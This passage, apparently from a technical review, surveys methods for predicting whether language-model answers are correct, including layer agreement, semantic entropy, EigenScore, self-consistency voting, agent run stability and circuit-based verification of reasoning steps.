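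Models trained to reason at length provide the strongest evidence that late settling can be a good sign. For every token a model wrote, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, compared each layer's probabilities with those of the final layer. They call a token "deep-thinking" if the probabilities become close only in the last 15% of layers. They tested eight versions of reasoning models, including OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-20B and 120B, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Responses with a higher share of deep-thinking tokens were more often right, with a mean correlation of 0.69 over 32 combinations of model and test, only two of which showed a negative correlation.

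That figure overstates how well the share predicts whether a single answer is correct. Chen and colleagues sorted the responses into five groups and correlated the groups' average accuracies, which removes most of the variation between individual responses. Their voting experiment is more informative. For each question, they generated 48 responses and counted votes only from the half with the highest share of deep-thinking tokens. On a 2025 mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-120B scored 94.7% with this method and 92.7% when all 48 responses were counted. On another competition, it scored 80.0% with either method. The first 50 tokens were enough to choose which half to count, so the method used about half as much computation.

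The result doesn't directly contradict that of Xie and colleagues, who looked only at the final answer. In a long solution, filler words settle early, while tokens that follow an equals sign settle late. A high share of late-settling tokens may simply mean more calculation and less filler. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the answer "13" settled in earlier layers as the model repeated it. High agreement at the end of a solution may therefore partly reflect the model copying a result it has already written, whether right or wrong.

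### Penalising disagreement while the model writes

Instead of scoring finished answers, CoCoA, a method that Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026) describe in *Listen to the Layers*, uses disagreement to choose what the model writes. Where several next tokens are plausible, the program generates a short continuation from each. It takes the average hidden state of each continuation at every layer in the middle third of the network, and measures the cosine distance between successive layers. This distance is zero if two hidden states point in the same direction, and grows as the angle between them widens. The program then picks the continuation with the highest

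log *p* − *α* × *D*

where *p* is the probability of the continuation, *D* is the average distance and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. A variant multiplies the penalty by −log *p*, so that it falls most heavily on improbable text.

*D* differs from layer agreement because it doesn't use a decoded answer. How far a layer rotates the hidden state doesn't determine whether the top-ranked word changes. Like the weighted vote, CoCoA compares candidates for the same prompt, so its gains can't come from differences in difficulty between questions.

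On TruthfulQA, the variant raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 37.8% to 50.2%. The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. With the penalty switched off (*α* = 0), the score was 42.2%, so about a third of the gain came from comparing whole continuations instead of single tokens. This change accounted for nearly three quarters of the gain in the share of truthful answers.

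The benefit also depended on the model. Mistral-7B gained 3.5 points, but Alibaba's Qwen2.5 lost about 2.5 points in its 14-billion-parameter version and was almost unchanged at 32 billion. The 14-billion version became more truthful, but mainly as it declined to answer more questions (37%, up from 23%). CoCoA needs no training data, and it helped Llama slightly on other tasks, by 1.2 points on school mathematics and 3.8 on the truthfulness of news summaries. However, someone still has to choose *α*, and the best value may differ between tasks.

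### How hidden states move during reasoning

Hidden states also change from one part of a written solution to the next. Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, divided solutions into blocks of 500 tokens and averaged the hidden states in each block, separately for each layer. They then measured three properties of the path that these averages follow:

- Net change is the distance from the first block to the last, divided by the number of blocks.
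- Cumulative change is the sum of the distances between successive blocks.
- Aligned change is how closely each step points in the overall direction, from 1 (the same direction) to −1 (the opposite one).

In a two-dimensional example, one solution moves from (0, 0) through (3, 0) to (6, 0), and another moves from (0, 0) through (3, 4) to (6, 0). Both have a net change of 6/3 = 2. The direct path has a cumulative change of 6 and an aligned change of 1, while the detour has a cumulative change of 10 and an aligned change of 0.6.

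Vilas and colleagues tested three reasoning models with about 14 billion parameters on science questions, competition mathematics and route planning. In correct solutions, the models' internal states ended further from where they started, moved more directly and wandered less. The three measures had mean AUROCs of 0.71, 0.74 and 0.73 (with the sign of cumulative change reversed). Chain-of-embedding measures, which track the size and angle of changes between layers, reached 0.58 and 0.67. Measures based on the probabilities of the final answer did no better than 0.59.

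Some of this advantage could come from question difficulty, since harder problems tend to produce longer solutions and more errors. Length also affects the formulas directly, because each extra block adds to cumulative change and increases the number that net change is divided by. In a second experiment, the researchers sampled solutions to one problem at a time, accepted the first to pass a threshold, and took a majority vote of five if none did. This method was on average 2.6 points more accurate than always voting and used about half as many tokens. Choosing the shortest of the five solutions lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

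The change in accuracy ranged from −1.4 to +14.1 points, depending on the model, the task and the measure. The largest gain came from a set of only 30 problems, in which each problem counts for 3.3 points. The researchers set the thresholds on part of each dataset and tested them on the rest, so the results don't show that a threshold works on a new kind of problem. Early in a solution, net change was the better predictor for science and mathematics, while cumulative change was better for route planning.

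Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured the average change in hidden states from each token to the next, giving more weight to the layers that were changing most. In reasoning models, correct solutions showed more change than incorrect ones, even among solutions of similar length. The difference was small in subjects that depend on factual knowledge, and in Llama-3.1-8B, which isn't a reasoning model. This finding and the one about wandering can both be true, because a solution can vary a great deal from one token to the next and still make steady progress from one 500-token block to another.

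Neither supports the idea that a settled computation is a sign of a correct answer. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about models that reason in hidden states instead of words. Steps that get smaller and smaller are consistent with convergence, but the model may be converging on a wrong solution.

### Classifiers that read the layers

Trained classifiers often predict correctness better than these scores, but their success is weaker evidence that agreement between layers predicts correctness. If changes of answer in the late layers are usually improvements on some type of question, a classifier can learn to treat disagreement as a sign of correctness.

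In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a probe on a single middle layer, so their method doesn't compare layers, although they claim in their subtitle to detect "representational inconsistencies". They trained the probe for Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B on four sets of questions, with GPT-4o marking the answers. It had the best AUROC in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, with values from 0.76 to 0.94 when its input included the answer as well as the question. In those ten cases, its AUROC was 0.002 to 0.123 higher than the strongest rival's.

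The probe for Qwen2.5-7B also transferred fairly well, mostly scoring between 0.75 and 0.93 when trained on one dataset of questions and tested on another. A version that uses only the question scored between 0.72 and 0.88. It runs before the model has written anything, so it can't be measuring agreement about an answer. It presumably detects whether the model is likely to answer questions on the subject correctly, which is useful for passing hard questions to a stronger model. But it gives every answer to the same question the same score, so it can't distinguish right answers to that question from wrong ones.

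Other classifiers take information from many layers. *LLM Microscope* gives its classifier the rank and probability of the chosen token at every layer, along with measures of each layer's uncertainty. On trivia questions, the classifier was 4 to 19 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. Since the classifier receives all these features together, its accuracy doesn't show how much agreement between layers contributed.

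*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether disagreement between the attention and MLP outputs within each layer helps identify wrong answers. A classifier using the uncertainty of the attention output, the MLP output and the combined hidden state at each layer reached AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.94 on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Adding a measure of the disagreement raised AUROC by only 0.001 on average and by at most 0.006. Disagreement between different layers might add more. Some of the answers in this test came from the datasets instead of the models, and errors in someone else's text may be easier to detect than errors in a model's own.

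## Agreement between repeated runs

Anyone who can ask a model the same question several times can measure run agreement by comparing the answers. Unlike layer agreement, this doesn't require access to the model's hidden states. Run agreement is a less reliable sign of correctness when the model often repeats the same wrong answer.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced, measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. A program samples several answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. If *p*₁ is the share of answers in group 1, *p*₂ the share in group 2, and so on, the semantic entropy is

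*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …)

Suppose ten runs on the capital of Australia give "Canberra" five times, "Sydney" three times and "Melbourne" twice. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats. If nine runs instead give "Sydney" and one gives "Canberra", the entropy is 0.09 + 0.23, or about 0.33 nats. Someone who took low entropy as a sign of reliability would trust the wrong answer in the second case more than the correct answer in the first.

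The maximum score also depends on the question. Ten identical answers score 0 and ten different ones score 2.30, but answers to a yes/no question can't score above 0.69. A model that guesses on a yes/no question can therefore look more reliable than one that gets an open question right half the time.

Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Across five sets of questions, semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. Grouping answers by meaning sometimes fails. When Llama 2 gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one run and "1 October 1998" in others, the program treated these as different answers because the year doesn't imply the day, so the entropy was high although the answer was right.

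The figure of 0.790 covers all errors, including those that a model repeats each time. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites an experiment by Tan and colleagues that separates repeated errors from varying ones. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between samples, but only 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, for errors that recurred in all fifteen.

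### Estimating agreement from hidden states

Computing semantic entropy usually takes five to ten runs per question, plus a comparison of the answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate that performs as well with 41% fewer runs on average. Other methods save computation by using hidden states.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, still run the model ten times, but compare hidden states instead of asking a second model to compare meanings. For each answer, they take the hidden state of the last token at the middle layer. Their measure, EigenScore, is

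*E* = (1/*K*) log det(Σ + *α*I)

where *K* is the number of runs, Σ is a table of the covariances between each pair of hidden states, and I is the identity matrix. The determinant (det) is close to zero when the hidden states are nearly the same and grows as they spread out in different directions. The small constant *α*, set to 0.001, keeps it above zero so that the logarithm exists. An equivalent way to calculate *E* is to average the logarithms of the table's eigenvalues, which measure the spread in each independent direction.

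In one example, LLaMA-7B was asked which team had won the most Stanley Cups. It answered "the Detroit Red Wings" on every run, but the correct answer is the Montreal Canadiens. One eigenvalue was 5.23 and the other nine were 0.001, the minimum. With base-10 logarithms, which match the published scores, *E* is (0.72 − 27)/10 = −2.63. When asked what the princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor were called, the model correctly answered "electors" on every run, and *E* was again −2.63, so no threshold on *E* can separate the correct answer from the wrong one.

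EigenScore had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.83 for LLaMA-7B on four sets of questions. Its advantage was largest on questions about a passage, where it scored about 0.81, compared with 0.58 to 0.64 for the average token probability of a single answer. On trivia questions, where answers are one or two words long and it is easiest to define whether two runs gave the same answer, the single answer's probability was slightly better (0.836 against 0.827).

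Chen and colleagues also tried to make repeated errors easier to detect. They suspected that extreme values in the next-to-last layer cause such errors, so they clipped the highest and lowest 0.2% while the model was writing. This raised EigenScore's AUROC by only 0.006 to 0.012.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoid repeated runs on new questions by training a probe to predict semantic entropy. For each training question, they record a hidden state from one answer, sample ten more answers and compute the entropy. They then split the questions into high and low entropy at the cut-off that minimises the squared differences between the scores and their group's average. The probe estimates

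*P*(high entropy) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

where *h* is the hidden state and training sets *w* and *b*. Nobody has to mark the answers, because the labels come from the model's own runs.

| Method | Runs per new question | Second model to compare answers | Needs hidden states | Needs training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | About 10 | Yes | No | No |
| EigenScore | About 10 | No | Yes | No |
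| Semantic entropy probe | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |

Calculating EigenScore from the ten runs takes about 0.06 seconds per question, so nearly all of the computing time goes to the runs themselves. The probe also avoids those repeated runs, and it can work from the last token of the question, before the model has written anything.

The probes separated high from low entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95 on models from Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion parameters) to Llama-2-70B. Some of the highest values came from a set of biology questions that included many yes/no questions. These have low entropy anyway, so a probe could do well by recognising the type of question. A better test was to give Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although it had not been trained on such passages.

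The probes predicted correctness less well than full sampling did. On unfamiliar sets of questions, they did better than probes trained on marked answers, with AUROCs 0.02 to 0.11 higher. But a probe that reproduced semantic entropy perfectly would share its main weakness. The ten Red Wings answers would be labelled "low entropy" in its training data, just like the ten answers about electors.

### Voting and coinciding errors

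A program can also use repeated runs to choose an answer. In self-consistency voting, it samples several worked solutions and returns the most common final answer. The plain vote in Xie and colleagues' experiment worked this way. Some training methods reward a model for matching its own majority answer.

Voting works best when the wrong answers differ from one another. If three of eight runs give the right answer and the other five each give a different wrong one, the right answer wins with three votes against one for each of the others. If all five give the same wrong answer, that answer wins five to three.

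Althoubi tested whether written reasoning makes wrong answers match more often. Reasoning models usually also differ from other models in training, which makes comparisons hard to interpret. Alibaba's Qwen3 models avoid this problem because they can answer with or without written reasoning, using the same parameters. For each of 1,171 problems, Althoubi sampled eight answers from the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions in each mode, and eight from each of four other open models, or 74,944 answers in total.

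The measure is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, are the same. If *n* answers are wrong and *n*ₐ of them give the particular answer *a*, this is

*C* = sum over *a* of *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Five wrong answers that split three to two have *C* = (6 + 2)/20 = 0.4. The table gives the averages for Qwen3.

| Problems | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
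|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning than without. This may be because reasoning leaves only the hardest problems unsolved, and those might have a particularly tempting wrong answer. To check this, Althoubi looked only at problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning. The difference persisted in all nine comparisons that had enough such problems, and its median barely changed (0.124 instead of 0.133).

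Reasoning also reduced the number of errors. The share of problems on which most answers were wrong fell from 37% to 14%. These effects roughly cancel out, so on MATH-500, voting removed about a quarter of the errors in single answers whether or not the models reasoned.

Agreement remained a good predictor of correctness for Qwen3, though a slightly weaker one with reasoning. With reasoning, its AUROC on MATH-500 fell from 0.95 to 0.92 for the smaller model and from 0.96 to 0.94 for the larger one. On the other four sets combined, it fell from 0.87 to 0.81 and from 0.89 to 0.83, respectively. The pattern didn't hold on every set. Differences in difficulty probably account for part of these high values.

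Giving more weight to votes that looked more confident did not help. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes, using signals such as token probability, length and a probe's output, on eight models and five sets of problems. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than an unweighted vote, and the weighted vote chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. Althoubi did not test weighting by layer agreement, and gains as small as those Xie and colleagues got from it would be hard to detect with 83 to 500 problems per set.

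### How strongly agreement predicts correctness

The evidence that agreement predicts correct answers is weaker on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from three versions of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. The participants asked each question 50 times, using questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME. Agreement correlated positively with whether the most common answer was right in all twelve comparisons, but the rank correlations ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59.

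These correlations look weaker than they are, because a rank correlation with a right-or-wrong outcome can't reach 1. If half the answers are right, a perfect ranking gives only about 0.87, and a correlation of 0.20 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses Ding's data, also tests five open models, and reports AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.85 for agreement.

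GPT-4.1 was the clearest example of high agreement without high accuracy. On GPQA, its average agreement was 0.89, compared with 0.82 for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but its majority answers were right slightly less often (48% against 52%). It reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of the questions, and accepting only those answers would have lowered the error rate only slightly, from 52% to 48%. Agreement was a more useful filter for GPT-4.1 mini when it wrote out its reasoning. Its error rate was then 42% overall and 28% among answers with at least 80% agreement.

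When Ding shuffled the options, some of the agreement proved to come from a preference for a position in the list, not from the content of the answers. Each participant had also written their own prompt, which may have affected the results, so Ding repeated part of the test with a single prompt and a recorded version of each model. On 48 questions, the two models each got 48% right, but GPT-4.1 was again more consistent.

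Zhang and colleagues asked why the answers agree when the majority is wrong. They simulated independent runs that shared only the model's usual preference among wrong answers to each question, which they estimated from other batches of runs. For the GPT-4.1 models, this simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. For open models with 9 to 122 billion parameters, it reproduced nearly all of it. The participants' different prompts may explain the gap between the GPT-4.1 models and the open ones.

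Most of this wrong agreement therefore needs no explanation beyond a stable preference for one wrong answer, which can make even independent runs agree.

Multiple-choice tests also limit how well any score can do, because a lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one. Suppose a model with accuracy *a* knows some answers and otherwise guesses, with a chance *c* of being right. It then knows a share *K* = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*) of the answers, and Althoubi shows that the highest possible AUROC is

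*K*/*a* + ½(1 − *K*)*c*/*a*

Gemma-3-12B, for example, got 38.6% of GPQA questions right, where guessing would get 25%. That score corresponds to answering about 18% of the questions reliably and guessing the rest, which limits the AUROC to 0.735. The AUROC of agreement was 0.605, which is modest but closer to this limit than to a perfect score of 1.

Run agreement isn't always the best signal, even on open questions. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, gave DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 trivia questions. Agreement with three extra answers had AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.79, while the confidence the models stated alongside their answers had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94. Three extra answers allow only four levels of agreement, so many questions tie. Some wrong answers also got the highest agreement score, since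 all three extra answers supported four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. With so few errors, the exact AUROCs are uncertain.

### Errors that every run repeats

Sometimes the prompt lacks information needed for the right answer, and asking again can't supply it. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, give the example of a contract that defines "Trademarks" as only the names in an attached list. Another clause requires a distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. A model that sees only this clause may apply the word's usual meaning and wrongly conclude that the distributor must also report use of a similar name that isn't on the list.

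Wu and Xiao tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on 761 multiple-choice questions about made-up vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Without the definitions, the model got 229 wrong. On 93 of these, ten further runs all gave the same wrong answer. A majority vote corrected only 38% of the 229 errors. Disagreement between runs predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.62 on a subset of 456 questions. The AUROC was only 0.56 for familiar words that the vocabulary had redefined, which caused the most errors.

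They also tested whether supplying a definition makes errors easier to detect, using a model's stated confidence instead of agreement between runs. The stated confidence of the model, Jev, had an AUROC of 0.64 without definitions and 0.82 with a short explanation based on the source. But the explanation also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the remaining errors may simply have been easier to detect.

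Where the definition came from mattered more than any confidence signal. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 70% to 97% when it was given the original definition, but only to 71% when it wrote its own explanation of the term without seeing the source. With its own explanation, the model corrected 86 errors but made 79 new ones.

Models can also repeat errors when the evidence is in their input. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lawal, Oli and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on questions about images from inside the digestive tract. One image showed the cecum, a pouch at the start of the large intestine. Lingshu-32B, a medical model from Alibaba, answered "Colon" in eight of ten runs and "Cecum" in the other two. A consistency check that scores answers from 0 (no contradictions between runs) to 1 gave "Colon" a score of 0.105, which was low enough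 to pass as reliable.

Across the five models, 8.9% of wrong answers had at least 80% agreement between runs. For Lingshu-32B, the figure was 20.4%. Semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.49 on this test, which is no better than guessing. Repeated errors were too rare to fully explain that result. Right answers must have varied about as much as wrong ones. The highest uncertainty at any single token did better, with a mean AUROC of 0.66, and needed only one run.

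A trained classifier that reads hidden states did much better still, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.93. Unlike semantic entropy, it learned from labelled examples in the same collection. Every image came with the same twelve types of question, so the classifier may partly have learned which types each model tends to get wrong.

### Whether an agent has settled

An agent is a model that works in steps and uses tools such as a search engine, so its runs can differ in the path they take as well as in the answer. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta tested whether similar hidden states partway through are a sign that the runs will take similar paths. They gave an agent built on Llama-3.1-70B 100 questions that required it to look up facts, and ran it ten times on each. At a given step, they took the hidden state **h** of the last token in each run and calculated

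similarity = average over all pairs of runs *i* and *j* of (**h**ᵢ · **h**ⱼ) / (|**h**ᵢ| |**h**ⱼ|)

Agreement between repeated runs is the cosine of the angle between two runs' hidden states, averaged over all pairs of runs. Ten runs, for example, form 45 pairs. The average is 1 if all the hidden states point in the same direction.

Mehta and Datta measured how much the paths differed by dividing the standard deviation of the number of steps by its mean. They searched 55 combinations of step and layer for a link between this measure and the similarity of hidden states. At the fourth step and the 40th of 80 layers, questions whose runs had more similar hidden states had less variable run lengths (a correlation of −0.35 over 94 questions). The result remained significant after a correction for the search, and it accounts for about 12% of the differences between questions in how much run length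 varied.

The correlation was −0.57 on the easy questions and near zero (−0.02) on the hard ones. The general pattern recurred in two other open models, Qwen-2.5-72B and Phi-3-Medium-14B. Llama's correlation was stronger, at −0.83, on a set of 50 yes/no questions.

Much of the effect probably comes from what the agent reads. Runs that retrieve the same documents have similar text to process and act on, which could make both their hidden states and their lengths alike. Mehta and Datta compared the retrieved text across runs, giving more weight to rare words. This similarity predicted variation in run length better (−0.63) than the hidden states did. When they controlled for the full text, the correlation with hidden states disappeared (0.09, not significantly different from zero). Most of it remained (−0.31) when they controlled only for which documents the agent had retrieved.

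Hidden-state similarity didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones either. It averaged 0.903 on the 62 questions that the agent got right in at least 80% of runs, and 0.932 on 21 questions where the agent usually gave the same wrong answer. The difference wasn't statistically significant, although a modest difference could go undetected in groups this small. Run length was more informative, since it varied about twice as much on the questions that the agent consistently got wrong (0.235 against 0.112).

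The marking may also have made the comparison less reliable. In the main experiment, the agent got 64 of the 100 questions right on every run and 23 wrong on every run. In a later experiment with a more lenient marking rule, Mehta and Datta counted 89 of 100 as consistently right. Some of the answers marked consistently wrong in the main experiment may therefore have been right but worded differently.

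Mehta and Datta conclude that whether an agent has settled and whether it is right are separate questions. Comparing repeated runs can show whether an agent has settled without an answer key, even before the runs finish. Using three partial runs per question, a classifier separated the most stable questions from the most variable ones with an AUROC of 0.81, leaving out the middle 60%. A program could use such a signal to decide where to add runs or gather more evidence. It would also need a separate check of the answer before stopping early because the runs agree.

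Telling an agent to commit to a strategy didn't make it more accurate. At the third step, Mehta and Datta added either this instruction or neutral text of the same length. The instruction raised hidden-state similarity at the next step to 0.995, compared with 0.979 for the neutral text and 0.922 with no addition. Run lengths varied 28% less with the instruction than with the neutral text, but accuracy was 91% with the instruction, 90% with the neutral text and 92% with no addition.

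## The structure of the computation behind a reasoning step

A model can give the same answer at every layer and on every run and still be wrong, for example because it multiplied two numbers that it should have added. To detect this, researchers need to know which intermediate results the model formed and how they led to its output. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov et al., 2026) tests whether that structure differs between correct and faulty steps of written reasoning. Its method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), which Meta first released in October 2025, draws a graph of the computation at each step and trains a classifier to recognise the graphs of faulty steps. The method worked well on arithmetic and less well on logic and word problems, and a classifier trained on one kind of task was of little use on another.

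### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Individual neurons in an MLP block are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated concepts. A transcoder is a substitute trained to imitate the block. It has far more units, called features, but uses only a few at a time. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used transcoders to trace computations through small models. They found the features at least as easy to interpret as those of sparse autoencoders, which are similar but reconstruct a hidden state instead of imitating a block.

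If *x* is the hidden state that enters the block, the transcoder computes

*f* = TopK(*Wx* + *b*)

output = *Vf* + *c*

where *f* lists how active each feature is, and TopK sets all but the *k* largest values to zero. Training adjusts *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* until the output is close to that of the real block. Zhao and colleagues trained one transcoder for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each has 131,072 features, and at most 128 are active for any token.

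An attribution graph shows how the active features contributed to the model's prediction of one token. Its nodes are the tokens of the text so far, the active features and the likeliest next tokens. There are also error nodes, which stand for whatever part of a block's output its transcoder failed to reproduce. The edge from node *s* to node *t* has the weight

*A* = *a* × *w*

where *a* is the activation of *s*, and *w* is how strongly the output of *s* feeds into *t*. Suppose a multiplication feature has an activation of 3.0 and a connection of 0.4 to the output "98". It adds 1.2 to the score of "98". If another feature contributes −0.5, the two together add 0.7.

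Contributions add up like this only if researchers hold some parts of the model fixed. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) freeze the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the rescaling between layers at their values for the text being studied. A short prompt can still produce millions of edges, so the software works backwards from the output and keeps only the most influential nodes and edges. Zhao and colleagues keep enough of them to account for about 80% of the influence on the output.

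### From a graph to a classifier

Llama wrote step-by-step solutions to three kinds of problem: arithmetic expressions, Boolean expressions such as "(True and False) or True", and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. CRV draws a graph at the last token of each step and reduces it to a fixed list of statistics, which fall into three groups:

- Global statistics include the number of active features, the probability of the likeliest next token and the entropy of the output.
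- Node statistics cover how active the features are, how much they influence the output and which layers they are in.
- Topological statistics describe the wiring, such as how many steps separate the input from the output and whether a few hubs carry most of the traffic.

Density, one of the topological statistics, is the number of edges divided by the number of possible edges. A directed graph with *n* nodes has *n*(*n* − 1) possible edges, so one with 50 nodes and 245 edges has a density of 245/2,450, or 0.10.

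The classifier is a gradient-boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Its training labels came from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, which judged every step. For the arithmetic and Boolean expressions, a program also checked whether the simplified expression still had the right value, and Zhao and colleagues kept only the steps on which the program and Llama agreed. The word problems had no such check.

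### How well the graphs identify faulty steps

The table gives AUROCs for CRV and several alternatives. "Energy" is the negative log of the sum of e^logit over the vocabulary. It reflects the overall size of the logits, which is lost when the model converts them into probabilities.

| Method | Arithmetic | Boolean logic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRV | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Energy | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
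| Probability of the likeliest token | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Chain-of-embedding, real version | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Chain-of-embedding, complex version | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Linear probe | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

The two chain-of-embedding scores differ in how they combine the size and angle of the changes in a text's average hidden state. The real version scales the sizes and angles and subtracts one from the other. The complex version treats each size and angle as the length and direction of a vector, then adds the vectors. Neither score needs training. Both were designed for whole solutions, and on single steps their performance was often close to chance.

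Difficulty doesn't seem to explain CRV's lead on arithmetic, since it persisted when Zhao and colleagues compared expressions with the same number of operations.

CRV's lead over the probes is harder to judge. The probes are the fairest comparison because, like CRV and unlike most of its rivals, they train on labelled steps, but they did surprisingly badly. On two of the three tasks, the probe did best on the embedding layer, which comes before any computation. An average of embeddings reflects only which tokens a step contains, so a probe that does best there has probably failed to detect the signal, perhaps because it had thousands of inputs and very few errors to learn from.

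In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) got much better results with a linear probe on the same Llama model. The probe read the last token of a complete solution to a mathematics problem and predicted, with an AUROC of 0.81, whether the final answer was right. This makes near-chance probes look like a weak baseline, but it doesn't show that a probe would match CRV, because judging a whole solution is a different task from finding a faulty step. Comparing CRV with methods such as *HSRM* (2026), a small trained network that reads hidden states at the boundaries between steps, would be a stronger test of whether the graph is worth the extra work.

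A simple classifier can also use the statistics. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the decision trees with logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as the linear probe, the AUROCs were 0.90 on arithmetic, 0.76 on logic and 0.74 on word problems.

### How much of the signal is wiring

CRV seems to get most of its signal from which features are active and how strongly. The connections between features mattered least when Zhao and colleagues removed one group of statistics at a time and retrained the classifier on arithmetic. Without the topological statistics, which describe those connections, its AUROC fell only from 0.925 to 0.909. It fell to 0.896 without the global statistics and to 0.883 without the node statistics. The groups overlap, so removing one understates how well it could predict alone.

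CRV's global statistics include the probability and entropy of the output, which aren't structural and can be measured without building a graph. These can't account for most of the result, because CRV still did well without any of the global statistics.

The position of the graph also affects the results. A graph at the last token of a step describes how the model gets from that step to what comes next, when any mistake in the step is already in the text. Zhao and colleagues also drew graphs at the last token before each step. The AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.86 on arithmetic and from 0.76 to 0.69 on logic, and didn't change on word problems. Part of the signal in the main results may therefore come from the model processing an error it has already written. But the 0.86 on arithmetic, measured before the model writes the mistake, is still well above every alternative in the table.

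### Errors differ between kinds of task

If correct computations had a common structure, a classifier that learned to recognise faulty arithmetic should also recognise faulty logic. The next table shows how CRV performed when Zhao and colleagues trained it on one task and tested it on another.

| Trained on | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on Boolean logic | Tested on word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
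| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Boolean logic | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Word problems | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

Some of what a classifier learns carries over between arithmetic and logic, but very little carries over to or from word problems. Two of the values are slightly worse than guessing. Although word problems contain plenty of arithmetic, a classifier trained on arithmetic did worse on them than energy did (0.57 against 0.63).

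This is evidence against any general notion of a coherent computation, at least one based on these statistics. A classifier trained on all three tasks did well on arithmetic and word problems, but its training data included every kind of error it was tested on, so it could have learned a separate set of rules for each task.

Some of the failure may simply reflect differences in graph size. Decision trees split on fixed thresholds, such as "more than 300 active features". If word problems produce larger graphs than arithmetic does, nearly all of them will fall on one side of a threshold learned from arithmetic, and the split will barely distinguish between them. Rescaling the statistics within each task would show how much of the gap is due to size.

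The same pattern appeared in code. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to lines of code that Gemma-2-2B had written, with GPT-4o as the judge. AUROCs were 0.80 for Python, 0.68 for Java and 0.72 for C++, compared with less than 0.60 for confidence and chain-of-embedding scores. Transfer between languages was weak, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.62, although the programming tasks were equivalent. The first author of the CRV paper also worked on this one, so it isn't an independent replication, and it doesn't compare the method with a probe.

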